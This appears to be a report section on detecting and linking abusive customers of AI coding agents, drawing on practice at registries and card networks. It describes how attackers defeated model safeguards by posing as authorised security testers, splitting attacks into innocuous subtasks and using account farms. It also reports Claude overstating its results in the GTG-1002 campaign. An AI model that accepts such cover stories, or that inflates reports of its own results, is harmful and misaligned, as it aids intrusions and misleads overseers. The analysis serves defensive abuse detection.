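Kelly and Saade describe how cloud providers combine the data points into a fingerprint of the user and the device. The telecommunications advisory committee they quote also recommends blocking automated account creation, writing rules that catch known fraud patterns, and working with payment processors to stop false identities. An existing customer who adds a product is low-risk because the provider already has that customer's payment history.

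Extra steps for doubtful new customers put off the impatient and can also give the provider more information. If a customer switches off a VPN, the provider can compare their real location with the address on the form and add the result to the score. This step works less well against someone who routes traffic through household internet connections, as the Alibaba-linked accounts did.

Payment processors check merchants more closely before letting them take cards, because they may have to cover the merchants' refunds. A processor typically asks what the merchant sells, its expected monthly sales, its typical sale size and how long customers wait for delivery. The wait matters because a furniture maker that takes payment three months ahead could go out of business owing three months of refunds. The processor then checks that the business exists and that its website matches the description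 it gave. It may also look the merchant up in MATCH, Mastercard's shared list of merchants whose card-processing contracts were ended for reasons such as fraud or too many disputes.

Processors can also accept a new merchant but cap its volume, delay its payouts or hold back part of its takings as a reserve against disputes. Afterwards, they can compare its actual sales with the figures it declared. A processor will call a florist who expected $5,000 a month and takes $200,000 in the first week.

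A coding service could adopt some of this by asking new business customers what they plan to build and starting them on a low limit. The reserve would be less suitable, because it would cover the coding service's own losses but not those of its customers' victims.

### How well registries predict abuse

Domain registries provide the best available evidence on sign-up scoring because they have published accuracy figures. EURid, the registry for .eu, scores each new name and keeps a suspicious one inactive until the registrant confirms their details. The research behind this system, described in *Detecting and preventing DNS abuse in .eu* (Desmet, 2019), found that at most 20 campaigns produced 80% of malicious registrations. One campaign used a single invented registrant for 41 days. Another used a software tool to generate 98 fake people and registered names made of Dutch words in batches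 of 8, 16, 24 or 32.

Bulk registration leaves patterns, and the .eu system uses two models to find them. One scores the reputation of the registrar, name servers, email provider and phone number behind a registration. The other measures how closely the registrant's details resemble those in earlier malicious registrations. Spooren, Vissers and colleagues (2019) report that the system contributed to the takedown of 58,966 registrations in 2018.

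SIDN, the registry for .nl, also wanted to catch scammers who register only one name. Its system, RegCheck, is a logistic regression that initially used eleven risk factors, such as suspicious character combinations and inconsistent contact details. APNIC's *Assessing the risk of new .nl registrations using RegCheck* (2023), a post by two SIDN researchers, compares it with rules that SIDN's analysts had helped to write. The rules caught 9% of the malicious registrations, and fewer than 1% of the registrations they flagged were malicious. The regression caught 48%, and 22% of those it flagged were malicious. Wabeke's *RegCheck* (2023) gives later results from live use.

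In the table, recall is the share of malicious registrations that the system flagged, and precision is the share of flagged registrations that were malicious.

| System | Recall | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| .eu, test on historical data | 66% | 85% | Desmet |
| .eu, in use, July 2017 to December 2018 | 86% | 72% | Desmet |
| .nl, test on historical data | 48% | 22% | APNIC |
| .nl, in use, February to June 2023 | 9% | 20% | Wabeke |

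A flag from the Dutch system appears to be stronger evidence of abuse than a flag from the .eu system, even though the Dutch system's precision is much lower. In live use, the .eu system flagged 86% of malicious registrations and 2.9% of honest ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of abuse by about 30. The Dutch test figures imply a multiplier of about 190. The Dutch system's precision is lower because abuse is rarer in its data. Only 0.15% of new .nl names drew an abuse report within 30 days, while the .eu figures imply that about 8% of registrations were malicious, in a period with some very large campaigns. The comparison is rough, since most of the abuse recorded for .eu was spam and the Dutch figures come from the reports of one security company, Netcraft.

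The fall in Dutch recall to 9% is also partly due to how recall was measured. RegCheck had flagged only 46 of the 488 names that Netcraft reported, but this count omits any flagged names that SIDN took offline before anybody reported them. Analysts judged 425 of the flagged names to be high-risk. If all of those would otherwise have been reported, recall was nearer 50%, though nobody can check that assumption.

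Nobody knows the true base rate of malicious registrations either. Wabeke (2022), in *Comparing methods that identify malicious registrations*, put it at 0.11% based on Netcraft's reports. When SIDN's staff examined 968 random registrations, they judged 48 malicious, about 5%. At the lower rate, the most selective of the three methods compared would flag 48 registrations a day, 3 of them correctly. At the higher rate, it would flag 129, 86 of them correctly. A coding service that counts only the abusers it has caught could underestimate its own base rate by a similar factor.

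SIDN asks suspicious registrants to prove their identity. From January to September 2023, it used two procedures to check registrants flagged by RegCheck. In one, 10 of 258 registrants passed, and in the other, 12 of 208 did. Most of the rest were presumably abusers, but some may have been honest people who missed the email or gave up on a cheap domain.

Belgium's registry accepts many more false alarms. According to DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025), holding back about 30% of registrations catches about 80% of the fraudulent ones, so a held registration is only roughly three times as likely to be fraudulent as the average registration. In the seven months after the system launched in March 2024, fraudulent registrations fell by 30% compared with the same months a year earlier, but there was no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

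Flagging many legitimate customers is defensible when the penalty is small. In SIDN Labs' *DNS Belgium and SIDN collaborate on ML project*, DNS Belgium's head of research says it is worthwhile to send 200 identity requests to stop 20 malicious registrations. A registrant who receives a request keeps the name and can use it once the check is complete.

### What draws abusers to a registrar

*INFERMAL*, an ICANN-funded study by Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), investigated why abusers choose one domain registrar over another. The researchers began with 534,000 phishing links from blocklists published between August 2023 and January 2024. To exclude hacked sites, they kept only domains registered within 90 days before the listing and shut down within a month after it. That left 14,474 malicious domains at registrars whose prices and services they could look up. For comparison, they sampled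 about 15,400 legitimate domains according to registrars' market shares.

They recorded 73 features of what registrars and registries offered and required. They tested some by hand, for instance by trying to open accounts with impossible phone numbers or by adding names like "facebook-login-page" to the shopping basket. Two registrars refused such names.

The first statistical model relates some of these features to the number of malicious domains at each combination of registrar and domain ending, holding the other features constant.

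| Feature | Associated change in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| Ordinary price lower by $1 | +6.6% |
| Discount of $1 | +49% |
| API for opening accounts or registering names | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Cryptocurrency accepted | +30% |
| Bank transfer accepted | −74% |
| Email or phone checked before purchase | −70% |
| Restrictions on who may register | −63% |

The study's abstract applies the 49% figure to any one-dollar reduction in the fee, but in the model it applies only to discounts. Shutting down malicious domains faster made almost no difference, probably because a phishing page can succeed within hours.

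These numbers are associations, and some probably overstate the effect of the feature. The model's 14 features don't include the total number of domains a registrar sells. A large registrar is more likely to offer an API and also has more customers of every kind, including criminals. Free security certificates were associated with 81% fewer malicious domains. Phishers seem to have little reason to avoid certificates, which make a phishing page more convincing, so the figure probably reflects something else about the registrars that offered them.

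A second model compares malicious domains with honest ones, which largely removes the problem of size. Only discounts and restrictions stood out. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by about 1.3%, and restrictions lowered them by about 19%. The effect of restrictions is much smaller than the 63% in the first model, perhaps because restrictions keep away honest customers too. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) adds that .dk and .cn both verify identity, yet .cn is among the most abused endings. The discount result is the most reliable because it appears in both models, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

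The evidence for restricting anonymous payment is weaker. Cryptocurrency was associated with more abuse in the first model, but payment methods did not distinguish malicious from honest domains in the second. Credit cards were available for 99.7% of the malicious registrations, and an abuser with stolen card details has little need for cryptocurrency. The researchers could not see which payment method each customer had used.

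The EU's 2018 anti-money-laundering directive lets issuers sell a prepaid card without identifying the buyer if the card holds no more than €150, but they must identify anyone who spends more than €50 in a single online payment. Entry-level coding subscriptions have typically cost around $20 a month, well below the €50 limit, so a coding service that wants to know who is paying would have to refuse such cards itself.

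### Free credits and automated sign-up at AI services

Nobody has published a study like INFERMAL for AI companies, so applying its results to them is an inference. A free credit is like a 100% discount, and it probably attracts abusers even more strongly because they can resell it. Okta describes a reseller that claims to offer cheap AI access paid for with start-up credits, which run up to $350,000 at Google and $100,000 at Anthropic. Fraudsters use bots to register fake accounts, pool the credits and route their customers' requests through the accounts.

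Limiting the offer to new customers does not help if software can open new accounts. Nosyk and colleagues suspect that phishers use this method to claim first-time discounts repeatedly. A coding service can hardly withdraw its API, since many developers pay for it, but it can stop unvetted customers from opening accounts automatically. It can also check a phone number before granting the credit instead of afterwards.

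Stytch's *Stopping AI and LLM abuse*, a vendor's account of its own customer, reports that attackers opened thousands of accounts on Kilo Code, a coding agent, to collect free credits and resell them. Kilo Code already required a Google login, but attackers could buy or create Google accounts in bulk, and puzzles meant to stop bots worked only briefly. The team hesitated to require a payment card because most honest developers would not enter one just to try a new tool.

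Stripe attributes more than one in six sign-ups at AI companies to people with multiple accounts, while Every's *How Stripe is building for an agent native world*, an interview transcript, gives about 7%. Both figures are far above the base rate of 1 in 1,000 in the invented example. With a base rate of 7%, the same three signals would give a probability of about 94%.

However, these figures count people who cheat the service out of computing time. Intruders and spies are presumably much rarer, and a model trained on credit farming will mostly find credit farmers. Someone who opens one account, pays with a working card and then attacks a company may trigger no warning at sign-up. Stopping credit farms could still hinder some intruders by cutting off part of the cheap, anonymous access that resellers offer.

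### Honest developers who look risky

Many of the signals also apply to ordinary people. Some developers use a VPN because their employer requires it or because their government watches the network, and may be unable to switch it off when asked. Students share campus addresses and computers, have no company to name and are especially keen on free credits. Some people use prepaid cards because they have no credit history or want to limit their spending.

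A developer in a country where few people have bank cards may show several risk signals at once. She might pay with a virtual card issued abroad, which doesn't match her location, and connect through a mobile network that puts thousands of customers behind one IP address. These signals all result from where she lives, so a provider that multiplies the signals' likelihood ratios as if they were independent will overestimate her risk.

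Retraining can make this worse. DNS Belgium's training data counts domain names as abusive if the abuse is confirmed or if their owners have not completed the identity check after more than 120 days. The second criterion is a reasonable guess for a registry in a country where most people carry an identity card. If a worldwide coding service did the same, it would count honest developers who lacked an acceptable document as abusers, and the next version of the model would rate people like them as riskier.

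## What use of a coding agent reveals

Once an account is active, the provider can judge the customer's behaviour as well as the sign-up details. How much this helps depends on what the provider can see and whether anyone later tells it which customers did harm.

### What each industry can see

A cloud provider mostly sees its customers' work from the outside. It measures processor time, storage and network traffic because it bills for them, and it can tell which addresses a rented server contacts. It generally doesn't read what is on the server, and encryption often prevents it from doing so. A server that suddenly runs at full power may have been rented with a stolen card to mine cryptocurrency, or it may be rendering a film. Outside complaints help the provider identify misuse, for instance when the owner of a network reports that one of the provider's servers has been probing it.

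A payment processor sees the amount and time of each sale, the card, and whether the cardholder's bank approved the payment. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) require the acquirer, the bank or processor that handles a merchant's card payments, to compare the merchant's daily sales with its average over at least 90 days. The acquirer must also watch for refunds that exceed sales and refunds to cards never used to buy from the merchant. It cannot see the goods, so it usually learns from cardholders' disputes that a merchant has shipped nothing.

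A coding service sees the customer's instructions, the code, the commands and their results. This is true even when the agent runs on the customer's computer, because the model needs the result of each command to choose the next one. But a customer can have an agent write a program and then run the program without the agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used on-premises AI models, so Anthropic could see the system being built but presumably little of the surveillance.

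The coding service therefore has better evidence than the other two about what its customers do, but worse evidence about the consequences. A hospital whose patient records are stolen cannot easily tell which AI model the thief used, if any. Victims of card fraud, by contrast, routinely report it to their banks to get their money back, and the card networks use those reports to assess each merchant.

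### How card networks measure merchants

Visa (2025) calculates a monthly ratio for payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) ÷ settled transactions

Since April 1, 2026, Visa has classed a merchant in the United States, Canada, the European Union or the Asia-Pacific region as excessive if its ratio is at least 1.5% (previously 2.2%) and it has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in the month. Latin America and the Caribbean have the same limit and minimum. In Central Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the limit is still 2.2%, but the minimum is only 150 cases worth at least $75,000.

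Suppose a shop settles 100,000 online sales in a month and 800 of them are fraudulent. For each one, the bank files a fraud report and the cardholder disputes the payment. These count as 1,600 cases, so the shop's ratio is 1.6%, which is over both limits, although only 0.8% of its sales were fraudulent. Visa started counting both the report and the dispute in 2025 and raised the limits to compensate, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. Visa starts charging after more than one breach in 12 months, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* by the processor Checkout.com. At $8 per case, another month like this one would cost $12,800.

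A smaller shop with 10,000 sales and 700 cases has a ratio of 7%, but it falls below the 1,500-case minimum. The minimum makes sense because a few unlucky sales can distort a small merchant's ratio, but it also exempts small merchants that are plainly fraudulent. Visa partly closes this gap by also calculating a ratio for the acquirer's whole portfolio, which includes the small shop's 700 cases. The portfolio limits are 0.5% for "above standard" and 0.7% for "excessive", and PayPal's *April 2026 Release Guide* (2026) lists the fines as $4 and $8 per case. An acquirer close to the limit therefore has a good reason to drop the small shop, even though the shop is below the minimum.

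Mastercard divides the disputes a merchant receives in a month by the merchant's transactions in the month before. PayPal's *Excessive Chargeback Program* gives the example of dividing June's disputes by May's sales. A shop that is growing quickly can therefore look worse than it is. Mastercard keeps its numerical limits in a separate manual. Chase's *Mastercard Excessive Chargeback Merchant (ECM) Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) put the lower tier at 100 to 299 disputes and a ratio of 1.5% to 2.99%, and the upper tier at 300 or more disputes and a ratio of 3% or more.

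Mastercard plans to combine fraud and disputes in one measure from April 2027. The payment company payabl. reports that the new rules could catch a merchant with as few as five transactions, if it had at least $5,000 in disputed sales and these made up at least 5% of the total. These limits are provisional because, according to IXOPAY, another payment company, summaries of the change rely on a bulletin Mastercard has not made public.

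A coding service could easily count the tasks each customer runs, but it would struggle to count the harmful ones, because most victims could not report them. A monthly count would also come too late. In one of the break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the intruder went from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even Mastercard's rules for daily monitoring, under which trained staff must review alerts within 24 hours and act within 72, would be too slow. The service has to work out from a customer's use, as it happens, whether the customer is attacking somebody.

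### Content, sequence, volume and targets

The most obvious evidence is what the customer asks for and what the agent writes. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% had used it to disguise code so that security software would not recognise it. But software companies also disguise code to make it harder to copy, and security firms write imitation malware to test their own defences. A program that gathers all the documents on a computer may be spyware or a backup tool.

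Content reveals most when it shows the user's purpose. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month and had Claude Code write ransom notes that quoted the victims' finances. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a note outside fiction or a training exercise, but the note comes after the data has been stolen. At the start, the agent had a file of standing instructions that described the user as an authorised security tester working under support contracts.

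Even specialists can find content ambiguous. Anthropic flagged a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more dangerous or transmissible. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The Next Web reported that the company was worried because a military institute would carry out the research.

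The order of a customer's actions can reveal more than any one of them. An intruder typically explores a network, collects passwords, uses them to reach more machines and then copies data in bulk. Each step looks like routine administration on its own, but together they look like a break-in. They also look like a penetration test, in which a company pays somebody to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. An engineer who takes over an undocumented network may take similar steps, such as listing the machines, finding the stored passwords and moving the databases somewhere safer. The difference sometimes appears only at the end, when a tester writes a report for the owner or a thief sorts the data by value.

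Attackers can also break up the sequence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate agents, so that each task looked legitimate on its own. To see the attack, a provider has to reassemble the tasks across sessions and sometimes across accounts, which requires account linking.

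Volume and timing can show that software is running an operation. At its peak, GTG-1002 made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Another group, run by Chinese speakers, had 13 agents collecting material from websites on a schedule, and some of its research continued while its operators were away. But honest customers also work this way. Many companies run automated tests every night, and one that is converting an old program to a new language might leave a hundred agents working all weekend.

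A provider can allow for such differences by comparing each customer's activity with its own past activity, as Mastercard's 90-day rule does for merchants. This doesn't work for a new account, which has no past activity to compare, and it may not work for a stolen key. If a company's key normally handles 10,000 requests a day and a thief adds 300, the increase is 3%, less than the ordinary difference between a Monday and a Friday. The French-speaking activist who rotated among stolen keys relied on such increases being hard to notice.

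Failed attempts may be more informative than the volume of use. Criminals test stolen or guessed card numbers in bulk, and most attempts fail. Mastercard gives the example of at least 100 requests in an hour for one range of card numbers, with at least half declined. An agent that tries stolen passwords would also produce a long run of refused logins. A developer repairing a broken login page can produce many refused logins too, but normally on a single system owned by their employer.

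It matters whose systems the agent is touching. Commands often contain a domain name or an internet address, and a provider can look up who owns it. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic says a Russian-speaking criminal group tried similar techniques on roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Few penetration testers take on 30 clients in a week. But bug-bounty hunters may test for the same flaw at every company that offers rewards, and academic researchers scan large parts of the internet to count insecure machines.

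Evidence about targets also gets weaker once an intruder is inside a network. Companies use the same ranges of private addresses for their internal networks, so a command aimed at an internal machine doesn't show whose machine it is. To identify the target, the provider has to rely on earlier steps or on company names in the files the agent reads.

Still, targets can resolve a case when the other evidence is ambiguous. The Chinese-speaking group with the scheduled agents also searched for unknown flaws in a major security product and tested its findings in its own laboratory. Legitimate researchers do the same work, with the same tools and in the same order. But the group also tried, separately, to break into network devices belonging to several governments.

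### A risk score for banned accounts

Guru and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to measure which of these signals matter. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen because Anthropic had enough detail about what the users did. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are broad aims such as getting into a network or stealing data.

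They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which has three parts.

| Part of the score | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clarity of intent, technical skill, outside intelligence about the user and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and the interface, with the API and coding agents scoring highest |
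| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential harm, as judged by classifiers and investigators |

Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a case stays visible when one part is missing or unclear. In their example, a novice experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. The novice means no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know that its model had helped make it.

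Adding the points for threat, vulnerability and impact is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but it makes the score a poor basis for punishment. If the novice got 3 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, the total would be 48, which is above the average of 46.8 for the banned accounts. The researchers describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is and don't offer it as a prediction that an attack will succeed.

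Among the accounts Anthropic caught and selected, the share with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median number of techniques per account stayed at 16, but the mix changed. Developing malware and other tools became less common, while looking up accounts on a victim's system and copying data out automatically became more common. This fits the researchers' view that people are using AI for more of the break-in itself. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. The figures cover only the selected accounts, so they don't measure how abuse changed among all Anthropic's customers.

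The strongest marker of a high score was lateral movement, which means using one compromised machine to reach others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it scored 56.4 on average, nearly 10 points above the overall average. The scoring method may explain part of this gap, because the researchers say lateral movement is one of the activities they weighted most heavily. A filter for lateral movement alone would have missed 778 of the 832 accounts.

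Skill was a much weaker guide. The researchers removed it from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, and its correlation with the remainder was 0.28, which means it accounts for about 8% of the variation (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so it accounts for about 7%. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools, which may have made the result less reliable, since it is hard to tell how skilled people are when an AI model does much of their work. Anthropic nevertheless reached a similar view in September 2026, reporting that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

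The results for the interface are harder to interpret. The 80% share that had misused Claude Code doesn't show that abusers prefer it, since the study gives no corresponding share for honest customers. The study also found no statistically significant difference in risk between accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding agents. This is odd, because the score includes extra points for using the API and coding agents. If the totals were about the same, either the chat accounts scored higher on something else or the extra points were too few to matter.

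The study's biggest limitation is that it covered only accounts Anthropic had already banned. It had no comparison group of ordinary developers or legitimate security testers, so nobody can calculate from it how often any signal would flag an honest customer. Lateral movement, for example, appeared in 6.5% of the banned accounts. If it appears in 0.1% of honest accounts, its likelihood ratio is 65, and in a service where 1 account in 1,000 is abusive, an account that shows it has about a 6% chance of being abusive. If it appears in 1% of honest accounts, the chance is about 0.6%.

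Professional penetration testers often have to show how far an intruder could get, so more than 6.5% of them may well use an agent for lateral movement. If so, that use would be slight evidence of honesty within this group.

The score can therefore help Anthropic decide which offenders to investigate first, but it can't provide a false-positive rate. Anthropic could estimate one by scoring a random sample of customers and a sample of already vetted security professionals in the same way. Investigators would have to score the accounts without knowing which group each came from, because knowing that an account was banned would probably make its intent seem clearer.

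### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This story worked long enough for them to start the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

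People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a weakness, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, which penetration testers also use. Its own software connected those tools to Claude and kept track of the campaign.

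Counting techniques would not have singled out GTG-1002. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum score of 100, but it had used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. They attribute the danger to how the group chained the techniques together, which let Claude find a weakness, exploit it and decide where to go next without waiting for instructions. The catalogue of techniques lists the individual steps but has no entry for an AI model that chooses among them.

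But Anthropic calculated the score of 100 after a full investigation, when it already knew that the group had broken into government systems, so the score doesn't show that the method would have caught the group early. On the first day, the impact part of the score would have been much lower, and a believable cover story might have reduced the threat part too.

Anthropic says it is developing signals for three features of autonomous attacks:

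- the agent carries out many steps without a person intervening;
- the agent itself decides when to move to another system or change its approach;
- the agent operates outside tools through connectors, such as servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software.

All three signals are also selling points of a coding agent. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a website is slow wants it to check the server, move on to the database if the server looks fine, and use whatever tools are connected. The signals should be more useful when combined with evidence about targets, because few developers need an agent to work through the night on the systems of 30 unrelated organisations.

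They may also become less useful for ranking offenders. Guru and colleagues expected the software around the model to distinguish the most dangerous attackers as the techniques became common. Three months later, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that anyone could download frameworks that reproduce much of it.

Anthropic also noticed that GTG-1002 fed large amounts of data into Claude and got back relatively little text, which suggested that Claude was sorting stolen information for the group. The provider can measure this imbalance without judging the meaning of each request. But an analyst who asks an agent to find one error in a year of server logs produces the same imbalance.

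Investigators also have to be cautious about what the agent says it did. Claude often overstated its results during the campaign, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the roughly 30 targets. A transcript in which an agent says it has taken over a server is good evidence of what the user wanted, but it doesn't prove that the agent succeeded.

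### Telling permitted tests from break-ins

A penetration test and a break-in can involve identical prompts, commands and results. The difference is that the system's owner has agreed to the test, usually in a contract the provider never sees. GTG-1002 and the extortionist of 2025 both claimed to be doing authorised work. An honest tester might tell the agent nearly the same thing, so the claim is almost worthless as evidence.

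A customer's professional background isn't enough to tell whether they will misuse a coding agent either. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group that attacked government devices were computing students. One had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive security job at another. A provider that checked this student's career would have found a plausible young professional.

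Permission is also limited to particular systems, a particular time and often particular methods. Suppose a bank hires a tester to examine its website, and the tester finds a password that also opens a supplier's network. If the tester uses it to enter that network, the work becomes a break-in, even though the customer, the account and the contract are the same. A more obvious example is the extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Those companies had invited outsiders to look for flaws, not to steal their data and demand money.

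A provider can avoid some of these judgements by blocking work that hardly any customer needs. Anthropic automatically blocks activity such as ransomware development and mass data theft on its most capable models, and handles riskier dual-use work through a programme that vets security professionals. Vetting shows that someone does this work professionally, but not that the owner of a particular target has agreed to it.

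Only the owner can reliably say whether a test is under way. However, companies often keep a test secret from most of their staff to see whether they notice it, so the person who answers the provider's email may honestly say there is no test. If the company takes a day to find the person who signed the contract, a real intruder who works as fast as the one with the stolen token will have had full control for about 21 hours.

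## Recognising a banned customer who comes back

A ban stops a customer only until they open another account. To make it last, the provider has to work out which new accounts the same person or group runs. This inference, called account linking, can also uncover other accounts the banned customer already has.

### How account linking works

The provider first looks for details that accounts have in common. They may share a device fingerprint, a payment card or a network address, or be active at the same times. Their work may also look alike, for instance because every request starts with the same page of instructions. The provider can draw these links as a graph, in which each account is a point and each shared detail is a line, or edge, between two points. Connected accounts form a cluster.

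A shared detail is stronger evidence that accounts belong to the same person when few accounts share it. If five accounts pay with the same personal card, one person probably runs all five. A network address can be much weaker evidence. Suppose 200 accounts use the network of a shared office building, one person runs five of them, and the provider bans one of the five. Only four of the other 199 accounts, about 2%, belong to the banned person. If the provider banned everyone on the network, it would also ban 195 accounts that belong to other people.

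The provider can combine weak details by multiplying their likelihood ratios, as it does with sign-up signals. The odds that another account on the office network belongs to the banned person start at 4 to 195. Suppose that person's other accounts are 50 times as likely as a stranger's to have been opened within an hour of the banned one. For an account opened within that time, the odds rise to 200 to 195, a probability of about 51%. If the account also shares an unusual browser fingerprint with the banned one, and that match has a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability rises to about 95%.

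The provider then scores each cluster, for example by the number of confirmed abusers in it, the strength of the links and how quickly the accounts appeared. One confirmed case raises suspicion of the rest, but this suspicion should weaken with each further link. If each link is 95% certain, an account linked directly to a confirmed abuser's account has about a 95% chance of belonging to the same person. An account two links away has about a 90% chance (0.95 × 0.95), and one ten links away has about a 60% chance. A single score for the whole cluster would overstate the risk for accounts many links away.

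### How strangers end up in one cluster

Suppose a provider bans Ana for attacking a hospital. Ben rents a desk in the same building, so his account shares her network address. He builds websites from a popular free template that includes a page of instructions for the coding agent. Chloe, who lives in another country, uses the same template. If the provider links all accounts that share any detail, Ana is linked to Ben and Ben to Chloe. Chloe is then in a cluster with a confirmed attacker, although she and Ana share no details. If 3,000 other customers use the template, they are in the cluster too.

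The provider can avoid linking different customers' accounts by mistake if it ignores details that very many accounts share, or requires two unrelated details to match before it links accounts. Both remedies also help abusers, because someone who uses a busy VPN and a popular template then leaves few details that the provider can use. If a banned customer routes connections through a household's internet line, the provider may also wrongly link them to an honest customer who lives there.

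Several matching details can still mislead. When a company hires 20 engineers, they may all open accounts on the same Monday morning, from the same office network, on identical laptops, with the company's card and standard instructions. On these details alone, they look just like a fraud ring. The 95% in the earlier calculation depended on the details being independent, and in an office they aren't. The provider needs other evidence, such as an established company email domain or a phone call to the company.

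### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

The largest published cases of account linking involve distillation, or training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when other developers secretly distil Claude through fake accounts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

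Anthropic connected the accounts mainly through their internet addresses, the technical data attached to their requests, and the infrastructure they used. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times, as if software were spreading one workload among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made the operation harder to recognise. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms and confirmed Anthropic's findings.

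Linking a set of accounts to one operator doesn't reveal who the operator is, so Anthropic relied on other clues for that. It traced request metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of the MiniMax traffic fitted the company's published product plans, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

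Proxy services, which resell access through their own accounts, make this second step harder. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Linking the accounts could show that they all belonged to the network, but not which customer had sent each request. The same problem arose with the relay that carried the orthopoxvirus grant application. Anthropic traced the relay operator's logins to proxies that a banned account farm had also used, but this did not identify the relay's customers.

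The Alibaba case was larger. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic sent a letter about it to the US Senate's banking committee on June 10, 2026. Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had held about 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through some 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic put the total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The totals may differ because the two periods overlap only partly and the campaign may have grown after the letter. It is less clear how the 25,000 accounts relate to the two main pools of accounts that Anthropic described in September, the first of which contained nearly 5,000.

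The table gives the average number of exchanges per account for the Alibaba campaign and for two others that Anthropic reported in September. These averages show why linking accounts matters.

| Campaign | Period | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | about 25,000 | 28.8 million | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
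| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | 10 days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | 13 |

An ordinary developer can easily send 26 requests in a day, so a per-account volume limit would have missed much of this traffic unless a few accounts were far busier than average. Even 850 a day is plausible for a customer who runs an agent around the clock. The provider can see the scale only by adding up requests across the accounts.

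The content of requests can help to link accounts. Alibaba's software added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Sharing an instruction like this is better evidence of a link than sharing a popular website template, because few honest customers have a reason to use such an instruction. It presumably helped Anthropic find the accounts, though the company doesn't say so.

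Anthropic's attributions rest on its own records, which outsiders can't inspect, and the companies it accuses are its competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime who calls the Alibaba accusation an attempt to hold back China's AI industry. He also points out that distillation is a common technique, which is true but doesn't explain the fake accounts.

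Anthropic says it tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them all together. Banning them one by one would show the operator which accounts Anthropic had recognised and give it time to change the rest. But the abuse continues while investigators look for the linked accounts. This delay can do more harm during a break-in, when a hospital could lose its patient records in a few more hours, than when a competitor is copying outputs and gets a few more days of training data.

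Accounts used to copy a model are also easier to link than accounts used for a break-in. Copying a model takes millions of similar requests, while an intruder may need only a few hundred varied ones from two or three accounts. Anthropic's success against the copying campaigns is therefore weak evidence that it could recognise a careful intruder who comes back.

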